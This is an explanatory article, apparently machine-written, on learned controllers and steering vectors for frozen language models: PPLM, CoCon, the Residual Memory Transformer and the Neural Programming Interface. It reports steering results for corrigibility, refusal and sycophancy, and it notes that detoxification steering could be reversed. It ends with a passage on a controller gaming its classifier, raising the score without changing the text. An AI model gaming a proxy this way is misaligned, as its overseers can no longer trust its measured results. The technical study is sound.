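# Neural programming interfaces and learned controllers for frozen language models

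## What it means to control a frozen language model

A learned controller is a small trained component that changes a large language model's behavior while the model's own weights stay fixed. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and its weights are the numbers, sometimes more than a trillion, set during training. Retraining those weights for each new purpose takes a lot of computing, can damage other abilities, and leaves the developer with a separate copy of the model for every use. Some controllers are a few trained vectors at the front of the input, and others are whole networks that edit the model's internal state as it produces text. *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces* (Brown, Wingate and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early and explicit version, the Neural Programming Interface, in which a network takes a model's hidden activations as input and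 outputs values to add to them.

### From tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, that vector holds 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two blocks. The attention block gathers information from the current position in the text and from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block works on each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer ℓ the vector at a given position is

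h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map and writes to it by addition, and what it writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Editing a model from the inside can work because later layers process a vector added to the stream at, say, layer 20 in the same way as they process the output of earlier layers. Ordinary training does not prepare a model for such additions, but Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, list among their main contributions the finding that the additions work well anyway. The residual stream is one kind of hidden activation, the general term for vectors a model computes between its input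 and its output.

Some recent models carry several parallel residual streams at each position instead of a single vector. In the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, a learned matrix mixes these streams between layers. Each layer still takes in a single vector of the ordinary size, a weighted blend of the streams, so anyone injecting a vector has to decide whether to add it to that blend or to one or more of the streams.

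At the top of the stack the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A program then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, or takes the most likely one. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again. Each run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

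### What freezing saves

A model uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time. Freezing a model means holding its weights fixed while something else is trained alongside it or attached to it. Training a controller this way still takes considerable compute. It requires a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one, and a gradient, which measures how a small change in each trainable number would affect the loss. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes gradients one layer at a time, from the output back to the input.

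Suppose a controller adds a vector to the output of layer 10 in a 48-layer model. The vector affects the loss only through layers 11 to 48, so the gradient must pass back through all of them. The computer must keep intermediate values for each of those layers in memory, even though their weights do not change. Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022) reported in *LST* that methods training only about 2% as many parameters as the full model reduced training memory by at most 30%. *Memory-Efficient Transfer Learning with Fading Side Networks via Masked Dual Path Distillation* (2026) still describes backpropagation through the frozen layers as mandatory for the common methods.

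A controller can avoid this by never writing back into the model. The "ladder side network" of Sung and colleagues takes in the frozen model's activations and makes its own predictions, borrowing only the model's token table and output matrix. It used 69% less memory than full retraining, while other methods with a similar number of trained parameters used 26% less. Most controllers do write back, so training one by gradient requires access to the frozen model's weights, not just to a chat window.

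### Five design choices

Any controller can be described by what it reads, what it writes, where it writes, when it acts, and the objective it is trained on.

Some controllers read no input, such as a fixed vector that is the same whatever the user types. Others read the hidden activations or an instruction in plain English. What they write may be a constant or a correction computed for each token. A controller may act once near the start of the text, at every token after the prompt, or only when a detector fires. The timing matters because attention allows an edit at one position to influence every later one. The objective may reward text that resembles a set of examples, or text that a classifier labels as polite. Designers often add a penalty for straying from the original model, because a model that refuses everything would perfectly satisfy an objective that only counts refusals.

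The main families of methods differ in where they intervene. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare changes to the input, the weights and the activations. Turner and colleagues also list changes at the decoding step, where the model's scores become text. The choice among these four places also determines how far the gradient has to propagate.

| Where the controller writes | What it writes | Frozen layers the gradient must cross in training |
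|---|---|---|
| The input | Trained vectors in place of words (a learned prompt) | All of them |
| The hidden activations | Vectors added to the model's own, at one or more layers | Those above the lowest edited layer |
| Added weights | Small trained matrices in or beside the layers (an adapter) | Those above the lowest adapter |
| The output probabilities | Changes to the logits before sampling | None |

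### The fixed steering vector

The simplest thing to write into the hidden activations is one constant vector. If h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, v a direction in the same space, and α a number that sets the steering strength, the edit is

h′ = h + αv,

and the rest of the forward pass runs on h′. The direction v is a steering vector, and the practice goes by the name of activation steering or activation injection.

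Turner and colleagues obtained v from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model once on "Love" and once on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted one set from the other and scaled the difference, typically by a factor between 3 and 15. When they added the result to the model's activations, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Their method, called activation addition, requires no training, only forward passes and a search for a good layer and strength.

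A single pair carries the accidents of its wording. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many. Their prompts were multiple-choice questions with an answer letter, A or B, already filled in. One letter stood for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite, and they read the activations at that letter:

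v = (1/n) Σ_i [h(question i, answer with the behaviour) − h(question i, opposite answer)].

The mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means, so the method is usually called difference of means. It also works for two unpaired sets of examples.

The steering vector v was added at every position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, a model that Meta released in 2023, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, accepting changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 held-out questions from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. For refusal, the probability rose from 0.78 to 0.86 with the vector added and fell to 0.56 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it changed little, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Large values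 of the steering strength α made free-form answers worse, which limited its usable range.

Averaging removes only what the examples do not share. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the target concept, and v then contains those differences too. For example, Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by whether the answer letter was A or B. Averaging cancels that component if each letter stands for the behaviour equally often, but otherwise some of it remains in v. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that researchers also use "difference of means" for methods that subtract a single pair without averaging, and for methods that shift the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream, so two results under that label may concern different interventions.

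### A model with two tokens

Suppose a toy model has a two-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of two tokens, "comply" and "refuse". Its final vector is h = (1, 0), and its output matrix has the row (2, 0) for "comply" and (0, 2) for "refuse". Each logit is the dot product of a row with h, so the logit for "comply" is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and the logit for "refuse" is 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 for "comply" and 0.12 for "refuse".

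If v = (0, 1) and α = 1.5, adding αv = (0, 1.5) to h gives (1, 1.5). The logits are then 2 and 3, and the probabilities are 0.27 for "comply" and 0.73 for "refuse". The more likely answer has changed from "comply" to "refuse" without any change to the output matrix.

A real model normalises the final vector before it applies the output matrix, as the equations in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) show, and a vector injected at a middle layer still passes through many nonlinear steps. Nobody can therefore predict the injection's effect from the injected vector alone.

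The toy model shows one weakness of this method, which is that the vector adds exactly 3 to the logit for "refuse" however likely the model already was to refuse. For a second prompt with h = (1, 1), the logits are 2 and 2, so both outputs are equally likely. The same injection changes h to (1, 2.5) and the logits to 2 and 5, which gives "refuse" a probability of 0.95. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this failure to account for how much of the behaviour is already present among the major limitations of contrastive activation addition. A controller that reads h before changing it could adjust the injection accordingly.

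### Which cases count as learned controllers

A learned controller is a component that is trained, stays separate from the frozen weights, and changes the model's own behaviour at run time. Some familiar techniques meet only two of these three conditions.

A written system prompt, the block of instructions that a developer puts ahead of the user's message, is a means of control but not a learned controller, because a person wrote it and no training was involved. It can be about as strong as a steering vector. In Llama 2 13B Chat, an instruction to behave corrigibly raised the score on the questions above from 0.57 to 0.79, and the instruction and the vector together reached 0.93. If gradient descent tunes vectors to replace the written words, the result is a learned prompt, which does count as a learned controller. Wording that a program has optimised against a score seems to count too, since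 the optimisation serves as training.

Whether a fixed steering vector counts as a learned controller depends on how it was obtained. A vector found by gradient descent is a learned controller, and about the smallest there is, because it takes no input and adds a constant to the model's activations. A difference of means is harder to classify. It arguably has an objective, since the mean of a set of difference vectors minimizes the total squared distance to them, but that objective depends only on activations and doesn't measure the text the model goes on to generate. Turner and colleagues make the same distinction, between vectors computed with forward passes and vectors learned with backward passes. Difference-of-means vectors are best treated as a baseline that a learned controller should beat.

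LoRA is an adapter that trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside a frozen weight matrix W, so that a layer computes Wh + BAh. In that form it is a controller, separate from the frozen model. For deployment, though, a developer can compute W′ = W + BA once and discard B and A. *LoRA* (2021) presents this as an advantage, since the merged model runs as fast as the original, and *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) notes that the merged weights have exactly the original's dimensions. After the merge, there is no separate component to switch off or inspect, and the deployed weights are no longer the frozen ones, so the result is a fine-tuned model. Its outputs are the same as before the merge, apart from rounding, so whether a system counts as a controlled frozen model depends on how it is arranged, not on how it behaves.

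Steering vectors can also be merged into a model's weights if they act at every position. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a layer's computation as Wh + b, where b is a constant called the bias. LoRA changes W, and a steering vector changes b. The vectors of Panickssery and colleagues cannot be merged this way because they act only after the prompt, while a bias acts at every position. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat inserted adapter layers and trained prefixes as extensions of the network, for which the possibility of merging must be proved separately.

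A filter that blocks finished text fails the third condition, even if it is a trained classifier separate from the model and protects users well. It acts after the model has produced the answer, so it doesn't change any of the token probabilities used to generate that answer. The same is true of a system that discards the answer and samples another from the unchanged model. A trained component that lowers the scores of unwanted tokens before each draw does change those probabilities, so it counts as a learned controller even though it never changes a hidden activation. It intervenes at the output, where *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) also places its interventions.

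## Early networks that edited a frozen model's hidden state

The idea of using a small network to adjust a frozen model's hidden activations comes from machine translation and is older than GPT-2. In *Trainable Greedy Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Gu, Cho and Li (2017) froze a trained translation model and trained a second network to shift its hidden state at every word.

### Trainable greedy decoding, 2017

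Their translators were recurrent networks, the usual design before transformers. A recurrent decoder carries a single hidden state from word to word, here a vector of 1,028 numbers. It computes each new state from the previous state z, the previous word y and a context vector e, which summarises the relevant part of the source sentence. Greedy decoding, the simplest method, takes the most probable word at each step. It is fast but can't correct an early mistake. Beam search keeps several partial translations and returns the most probable complete one. This usually gives a better translation, but the computation grows with the number of candidates.

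Cho had found in 2016 that random noise added to the hidden state, over several parallel runs, could lead greedy decoding to a more probable translation. Better translations were apparently only a small change of state away. Gu and colleagues replaced the noise with the output of a network, the actor:

z_t = f(z_(t−1) + a_t, y_(t−1), e_t),

where f is the frozen model's update rule and a_t is the vector from the actor. The actor had one hidden layer of 32 units. Its input was the state and the context vector, 2,056 numbers together, and its output was 1,028 numbers to add to the state, which comes to roughly 100,000 weights.

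The actor was trained mainly to raise BLEU, the standard automatic measure of translation quality, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Gradient descent can't optimize BLEU directly because its derivative with respect to the actor's weights is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the decoder gives "house" a probability of 0.50 and "home" 0.40. A tiny change in the weights might move these to 0.499 and 0.401, but greedy decoding still outputs "house", so BLEU doesn't change. A large enough change makes the decoder output "home" instead, and BLEU jumps. Reinforcement learning often avoids this problem by sampling actions at random and making the successful ones more probable. That doesn't work here because the actor computes one fixed output for each input and has no probabilities to adjust.

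### The critic as a stand-in

Gu and colleagues trained a third network, the critic, to predict the score. The critic was itself a modified translation model, with layers as wide as the translator's. It took in the reference translation and the sequence of edited hidden states, and its training minimised the squared error

(R_c(z_1, …, z_T) − R(Ŷ))²,

where R_c is the critic's prediction and R(Ŷ) is the true score of the translation Ŷ. Unlike BLEU, the prediction varies smoothly with the hidden states, so backpropagation can carry a gradient from the predicted score through the states and into the actor. Training alternated between the two networks, with ten updates to the critic for each update to the actor. Once training was over the critic had no further use, and only the small actor ran alongside the translator.

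The trouble is that the actor improves BLEU only where the critic's prediction slopes the right way, and in early experiments the critic's gradients were noisy enough to make training unstable. "Critic-aware" training reduces the influence of bad predictions. For each source sentence the program decodes several times with a little random noise added to the actor's output. It compares the predicted score r_c with the true score r in each run, and weights that run's gradient by

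w = exp(−(r_c − r)²/τ),

where τ controls how fast the weight falls as the error grows. If τ is 0.01, for example, a run with an error of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.78 and a run with an error of 0.2 gets 0.02, so nearly all of the update comes from the first. An accurate score doesn't guarantee an accurate slope, but the weighting seems to have been enough in practice. Gu and colleagues say that they could not have trained all 16 of their actors without it.

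The 16 actors included two for each direction of translation between English and each of Czech, German, Russian and Finnish, one trained for BLEU and one for perplexity. Lower perplexity is better here because it means the frozen model assigns the translation a higher probability. Actors trained for BLEU often made perplexity worse, and those trained for perplexity improved only perplexity.

The actors brought modest gains, adding at most about one BLEU point to greedy decoding in the results that Gu and colleagues charted. Baseline scores ranged from 7.5 (English to Finnish) to 21.6 (German to English). Beam search without an actor added 1.2 to 2.8 points. Combining the actor with beam search still helped, though by less. Retraining the whole translator for BLEU may be a fairer comparison. *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding (2017)* reports that experiment for Czech and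 German, with the same baseline scores. Retraining added 0.35 to 0.93 points, which is in the same range as the small actor's gains.

Most of the visible corrections were to prepositions and superfluous words, but some were larger. For a Russian question about lasting peace between Arabs and Israelis, greedy decoding produced "Can the Long-term Peace be Out of the Middle East?" With the actor, the translation named both peoples and referred to peace between them.

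### Stable training without reinforcement learning, 2018

*A Stable and Effective Learning Strategy for Trainable Greedy Decoding* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), written by a group that included Cho and another of the 2017 authors, kept the actor but dropped the critic. The group ran the frozen translator over its training sentences with a beam of 35 candidates and kept the candidate with the highest BLEU score for each sentence. They then trained the actor by ordinary backpropagation to make the frozen model produce those translations greedily.

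This avoids the gradient problem because BLEU only selects the training examples, while the loss is the probability of a known sentence, which is smooth. The selected sentences were already fairly probable because the model had generated them, so a small change to the decoder state could be enough to make the model produce them. Consistent with this, on a German–English transformer, the length of the actor's vector settled well below that of the decoder state it was added to.

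Chen and colleagues tested recurrent, convolutional and transformer translation models on three data sets in both directions, for 18 combinations. The actor improved on greedy decoding in 17 of them, by up to 1.74 BLEU points, and in five it also beat beam search with four candidates. The recurrent models improved less consistently. On the smallest data set, their BLEU score rose from 23.57 to 23.59 for German to English and fell from 20.05 to 19.88 for English to German. On the same German-to-English data, the transformer produced 63.9 tokens a second and scored 27.15 BLEU with greedy decoding, compared with 59.8 and 28.36 with the actor, and 31.0 and 28.74 with beam search. The convolutional models, which had an actor in every decoder layer, ran up to a third slower than with greedy decoding.

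Retraining the entire transformer on the selected translations did about as well as the actor on the validation set, but no better. Freezing the weights apparently didn't hurt performance for a goal this close to what the model could already do.

### Plug and Play Language Models, 2019

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) brought activation editing to open-ended text. Its method, PPLM, steered the 345-million-weight version of GPT-2 towards a topic or sentiment. The trained part is a single-layer classifier with about a thousand weights per attribute. It takes the average of GPT-2's output activations over the text and estimates the probability that the text has the attribute, such as a positive tone.

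The edits go into the attention cache. For every earlier token, each attention block computes a key, which determines how much weight the token receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Programs store these vectors so that they needn't recompute them, and later tokens depend on earlier ones only through this store, H. For each new token PPLM does the following:

1. GPT-2 runs forward and produces probabilities for the next token.
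2. Drawing a token at this point would block the gradient, so PPLM averages all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back in as a provisional next token. The classifier scores the result.
3. Backpropagation computes g, the gradient of log p(a | text) with respect to the stored keys and values, and PPLM takes a step of size α in that direction: ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ. The exponent γ controls how strongly the gradient's length is normalised.
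4. PPLM repeats the scoring and the step, for three to ten steps in total.
5. GPT-2 runs forward again with H + ΔH in place of H, and the program draws the real token from the new probabilities.

For topics, a list of words can replace the classifier, and the score is then the log of the total probability of the listed words. The only trained component in that version is GPT-2, so strictly it isn't a learned controller.

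Without constraints, the procedure soon produces text that scores well but reads badly. PPLM therefore penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the edited next-token probabilities are from the original ones. It also blends the two distributions before sampling. The step size, α, must still be chosen carefully. At ten times the usual value, a passage about potatoes and science degenerated into the word "experiment" repeated to the end.

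Human raters judged 11.1% of unedited passages to be on the requested topic, compared with 46.9% of edited ones. Drawing ten unedited samples and keeping those that scored best on the topic reached only 15.8%, so editing had a much larger effect than selection. The evidence for editing is weaker for sentiment. Editing raised the share of matching passages from 19.3% to 39.6%, but picking the best of several unedited samples gave 41.5%, and the edited text was less fluent, at 2.79 on a five-point scale against 3.65. Combining editing with selection raised the share to 73.7%, with fluency at 3.29.

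PPLM also reduced abusive output when it used a toxicity classifier and reversed the gradient. Adversarial prefixes that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist text led to toxic continuations 63.6% of the time without PPLM and 4.6% with it. On three ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the rate fell from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4% for two, and rose from 8% to 10% for the third. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that nearly the same mechanism could make a model more toxic.

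PPLM's major drawback was speed, because every gradient step requires a forward and a backward pass through the language model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, timed PPLM on GPT-2-XL with ten steps per token and found that it took 3.116 seconds per token, against 0.060 for the model alone. At those rates, a 256-token passage takes about 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. GeDi, which uses a smaller language model to reweight the output probabilities, took 0.095 seconds per token.

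### Searching at run time or training once

PPLM and the translation actor both change hidden activations to raise a score, but they optimise at different times. PPLM searches for an edit while generating text, starting from zero at every token, and uses its classifier only to evaluate the text. It keeps nothing from the search for the next passage. The actor is trained beforehand on many sentences, so at run time it computes the edit in one pass through a small network. The Neural Programming Interface also works this way, and Brown, Wingate and colleagues compared it with PPLM.

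Search has advantages over a trained network. A new goal requires only a new classifier or word list, and a user can combine several goals and set the strength of each while the model runs. Search also computes each edit for the text at hand, whereas a trained network may generalise badly to text unlike its training data.

PPLM's edits follow the gradient of a classifier, much as the 2017 actor followed the gradient of its critic. Because the classifier and critic are both learned approximations, an edit can raise the predicted score without improving the text. PPLM's penalty and blending limit the damage by keeping the output close to GPT-2's own.

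### CoCon, 2020

In *CoCon*, Chan, Ong and colleagues (2020) returned to a network trained once. CoCon, short for Content-Conditioner, is a single transformer block inserted between the 7th and 8th of the 24 blocks in the same version of GPT-2. Besides the prompt, it takes a second text, from one word to a passage long, whose content should appear in the output. The first seven blocks turn both texts into activations. CoCon attends to both sets of activations and computes a new vector for the current position, which the remaining 17 blocks then process.

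Training needed no labelled examples, only 250,000 text samples that GPT-2 had generated. The program cut each 30-token segment in two and trained the block on four losses:

- **Self-reconstruction.** CoCon receives the second half as its content text and must help GPT-2 continue the first half with it. A mask hides the token that it is currently predicting, since otherwise it could simply copy.
- **Null content.** The content text is empty, and the continuation must still be fluent.
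- **Cycle reconstruction.** CoCon continues the opening of one sample using content from another. That output then serves as the content text for the second sample's opening, and the target is the second sample's original ending.
- **Adversarial.** A discriminator network learns to tell the activations of CoCon's text from those of the training samples, and CoCon learns to make them indistinguishable.

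The cycle loss was essential for fluency. Without it, perplexity under a separate language model rose from 70.8 to 150.8, presumably because the block had never been trained on a prompt and a content text from different sources. The adversarial loss seems to have hurt the results. Removing it improved perplexity and overlap with the content text, and human raters also found the output more fluent.

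Training took less than 24 hours on one graphics processor. According to the *GeDi* timings, PPLM uses that much extra computing to generate about 28,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because those timings were for a model more than four times as large.

Chan and colleagues used a single word such as "religion" as the content text to control topic, and the phrase "is perfect" or "is horrible" to control sentiment. In head-to-head comparisons, human raters found 75% of CoCon's passages on topic, against 46% for the best of ten PPLM samples. For sentiment, the figures were 66.7% and 50%, with CoCon somewhat less fluent. Some of this advantage may come from CoCon inserting the given word itself, which its training rewards. For example, one published sample steered with "is perfect" contains "a perfect match".

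A user can change how strongly the content text influences the output, without retraining, by adding a constant to that text's attention scores. Negative values make the output more like ordinary GPT-2's, and large positive values make it incomprehensible.

### The Residual Memory Transformer, 2023

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Controllable Text Generation with Residual Memory Transformer*, built a larger controller that changes the frozen model's logits instead of its hidden state. The controller is a separate encoder and decoder with about 16% as many trained weights as the frozen model, which was GPT-2-large in most of their experiments. The encoder processes an instruction, such as a list of words to include, a sentence length or a sentiment. The decoder attends to the text so far, the frozen model's last-layer activations and the encoded instruction. It then computes its own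 scores for the next token, which the program adds to the frozen model's logits.

Training took little compute because the controller writes only to the output. In pre-training, the controller learned to restore corrupted text from four million samples, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. It was then fine-tuned for each kind of task.

Access to the hidden activations still made a large difference. The full system included 93.8% of the requested words in its sentences, while a version without attention to GPT-2's activations included only 75.1%. The full system also kept its control better than ChatGPT when the sentence had to continue an existing passage. It included 91.8% of the words, while ChatGPT, with the request written into its prompt, dropped from 90.2% to 82.2%. However, raters scored ChatGPT much higher for fluency, at 8.8 compared with 6.4 for the controlled GPT-2.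 Zhang and colleagues attributed this gap to the size of the underlying model.

Generating 20 tokens took 0.88 seconds with the controller, 0.78 without it, and 37.39 with PPLM.

### The four designs compared

The translation actor is the closest of the four to the Neural Programming Interface because it also adds a correction to the activations. However, it was built to improve the translation of a given sentence, while the three later designs were built to target properties that a user chooses.

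| Design choice | Trainable greedy decoding, 2017 | PPLM, 2019 | CoCon, 2020 | Residual Memory Transformer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The decoder's state and the source context | GPT-2's output activations, averaged over the text | Activations of the text so far and of a content text | The text so far, last-layer activations and an instruction |
| What it writes | A vector added to the state | Changes to stored keys and values | A new vector for the current position | Scores added to the logits |
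| Where it writes | The recurrent hidden state | The attention cache | Between blocks 7 and 8 of 24 | The output |
| When it acts | At every word | At every token, after 3 to 10 gradient steps | At every token from the end of the prompt | At every token |
| Training objective | BLEU or perplexity, predicted by a critic; in 2018, the likelihood of selected translations | Correct classification of labelled text; the edits themselves come from search | Reconstruction of withheld text, plus three further losses | Restoration of corrupted text, then a loss for each kind of task |

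## How the Neural Programming Interface works

The Neural Programming Interface (NPI) makes trained corrections, like the 2017 translation actor, and uses a classifier that reads activations, like PPLM, but it needs the classifier only during training. Brown and colleagues named the design after application programming interfaces, which are sets of commands that let one program control another without changing its code. They used GPT-2 as the frozen model, mostly in its smallest version, and trained a separate NPI for each goal, such as making the word "cat" appear or keeping it out.

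### Two runs of the same model

An NPI is a function X from a chosen set of hidden activations, H_in, to a matching set of corrections, D_out. To control an output, a program runs the frozen model twice:

1. The model processes the input as usual, and the program records the activations at m chosen layers.
2. The NPI computes D_out = X(H_in), one correction for each recorded activation and of the same size.
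3. The model processes the same input again. At each chosen layer, the program adds the correction element by element and passes the sum on to the next layer.

The second run is necessary because the NPI reads every chosen layer before it writes to any of them. Once the model has computed layer 9, it is too late to change layer 2 in the same run. In the second run, the correction at layer 2 alters what reaches layer 9, so the program adds the layer-9 correction to an activation that differs from the one the NPI read.

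All the reported experiments controlled two layers (m = 2). The NPI that induced "cat" controlled layers 2 and 9 of GPT-2 small's 12, and the one that avoided it controlled layers 5 and 11. Brown and colleagues wrote that controlling one layer could in theory be enough in a model where each layer takes its input only from the layer before. They left open which layers work best.

### Controlling a window of tokens

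PPLM computes a new edit for every token. Brown and colleagues decided against this, partly because a single token often contains too little information to judge the text. GPT-2 splits many words into several tokens, and one fragment rarely shows whether a text is about politics. The researchers also expected that a controller acting on each token separately might learn the trivial solution of making GPT-2 repeat the target word.

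Each NPI handles w tokens at a time, with w = 10 for GPT-2 small and 15 for GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 first continues the prompt by w tokens without corrections, which takes w forward passes. The program joins the activations from all these passes into one long input, S, and the NPI computes the corrections for all w passes at once. GPT-2 goes back to the original prompt and generates w tokens again, with the matching corrections added in each pass. Each controlled token takes about two forward passes plus a share of one NPI run, with no gradient steps.

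The drawback is that the NPI outputs every correction before GPT-2 has written any edited tokens. Suppose GPT-2 on its own would write "the man sat down and opened the paper", and the first corrections change "man" to "cat". The later corrections still come from activations that the program recorded while GPT-2 was writing about a man. The NPI must therefore learn to predict, to some extent, which tokens GPT-2 will produce after the early changes.

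### Training data from GPT-2's own output

To create the training data, Brown and colleagues had GPT-2 continue passages from Wikipedia, Reddit and a corpus of books, running hundreds of thousands of forward passes. They gave each window of w tokens a label L of 1 or 0 using a simple rule, such as whether it contained the word "cat". They then stored the label, the window's activations S, and the input tokens, which are needed to repeat the run later with corrections.

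The label describes the text, but the data set pairs it with the activations. A network that evaluates activations can guide the NPI, but one that evaluates the finished text can't, because picking a token blocks the gradient, as it did for the 2017 actor.

Such labels make sense only if the activations determine the text, so the program generated all text with top-k sampling at k = 1, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. Suppose GPT-2 gives "cat" a probability of 0.3 and "dog" 0.4 at the last position in a window. With k = 1 it always outputs "dog", so the label is always 0. Ordinary sampling would give the same activations a label of 1 in 30% of runs and 0 in the rest.

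Brown and colleagues did not establish whether the method needs such strict determinism. The classifier may not need it, because every token GPT-2 draws, except the last, becomes part of the input to the next pass and so affects later activations in the window. Random sampling would be a bigger problem when the loss compares an edited run with the original, because the two would diverge by chance even if the NPI added nothing.

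The method also assumes that GPT-2 can already produce the target behaviour. Every positive example comes from GPT-2's own output, so if the behaviour never occurs, every label is 0 and a classifier has nothing to learn. The behaviour only needs to occur occasionally, because the program balanced the data by discarding many windows of the more common class. For eight of the 11 NPIs whose settings the appendix lists, the program also inserted target tokens at random into the input passages, which made GPT-2 more likely to use them in its continuation.

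### Three networks and their losses

Training an NPI requires two other networks, a content classifier Y and a discriminator Z. All three are plain feed-forward networks, and only the NPI is used after training. In the table, S′ stands for the activations recorded during the second, edited run.

| Network | What it reads | What it outputs | Weights, for GPT-2 small | When it trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
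| NPI (X) | S | Corrections for the whole window | 15.4 million | After the classifier |
| Content classifier (Y) | S or S′ | Probability that the window shows the target behaviour | 1.8 million | Before the other two, and in some experiments alongside them |
| Discriminator (Z) | S or S′ | Probability that the activations come from an edited run | 3.8 million | Together with the NPI |

The losses use binary cross-entropy,

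BCE(p, ℓ) = −ℓ log p − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p),

which grows as a predicted probability p moves away from the label ℓ. The classifier minimises BCE(Y(S), L) on unedited windows. Once it labels unseen windows well, training of the other two begins. The discriminator minimises BCE(Z(S), 0) + BCE(Z(S′), 1), and the NPI minimises

E = γ · BCE(Z(S′), 0) + α · BCE(Y(S′), ℓ_target) + β · MSE(S′, S).

The γ term encourages fluency. It is small when the discriminator classifies edited activations as genuine, which discourages corrections that push GPT-2 into states it would never reach by itself. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced this kind of adversarial training, which CoCon also used. In theory, given enough capacity, it gives the generated samples the same distribution as the real data. The NPI can still change GPT-2's behaviour because the data set is balanced, so many of the genuine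 windows that the discriminator sees contain the target word. By making the activations resemble those windows, the NPI can steer GPT-2 towards the target word and keep the γ term small.

The α term is for content and is the only term that depends on the goal. If the goal is to induce a behaviour, ℓ_target is 1 and the term equals −log Y(S′). If the goal is to avoid it, ℓ_target is 0 and the term equals −log(1 − Y(S′)). For example, if the classifier gives an edited window a 20% chance of containing "cat", the term is 1.61 for an NPI meant to induce the word and 0.22 for one meant to avoid it.

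The β term is the mean squared difference between the edited and original activations. It is meant to provide stability by keeping the new text close to what GPT-2 would have written without the edits. It also works against the content term to some degree, since any change of wording alters the activations in later passes.

Ten of the 11 listed NPIs used γ = 3, α = 10 and β = 1, so content had the largest weight. The NPI for avoiding offensive language used γ = 2, α = 10 and β = 0. With β = 0, only the fluency term limited how far the edited activations could move, and that term doesn't require the new text to resemble the original.

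### Whether the classifier must supply gradients

Brown and colleagues say that their approach, unlike PPLM, works with any discriminator algorithm, including one that provides no gradients to the NPI, but their loss doesn't support this claim.

The training procedure was hard to follow even for specialists. One reviewer of Brown and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference found the interaction between the three networks unclear and saw no loss on the NPI's output, D_out. The conference's meta-review called Brown and colleagues "imperfect but interesting" and asked for a clearer account of the data and training. The missing link is S′. At an edited layer, the recorded activation is the model's own value plus the correction, so a small change in the correction changes S′ directly. With θ for the NPI's weights and E_c for the content term, the chain rule gives

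∂E_c/∂θ = ∂E_c/∂Y · ∂Y/∂S′ · ∂S′/∂θ.

If Y were a decision tree, or a rule that checks the text for "cat", its output would be flat almost everywhere, like BLEU. The middle factor, and therefore the whole product, would be zero. The NPI would then learn only from the fluency and stability terms, and it can satisfy both by adding nothing.

The rule that assigns the labels needs no gradient. It can be any procedure, even a person reading the text, because the classifier learns a smooth approximation of the labels. The critic in the 2017 translation work served the same purpose, as a substitute for BLEU.

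Training without gradients from Y is possible with a different algorithm. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trained a text generator by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's score for each finished sequence only as a reward. The published NPI could not be trained this way without changes because, like the 2017 actor, it computes one fixed output for each input.

Judging activations instead of text saves some computation, because the gradient doesn't have to pass through the layers above the higher of the two edited ones. But the gradient is incomplete. An early correction can change which token GPT-2 picks, and that token affects every later pass. The values in S′ reflect this effect because GPT-2 generates the edited text during training, but no gradient passes through the choice of token. The NPI therefore gets a signal about how to shift each activation, but not about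 how changing an earlier word would have helped.

### How a controller can exploit its classifier

Before NPI training starts, the classifier has been trained only on activations from ordinary runs of GPT-2. The NPI then produces activations unlike these, and its loss falls when they raise the classifier's output, whether or not the text changes.

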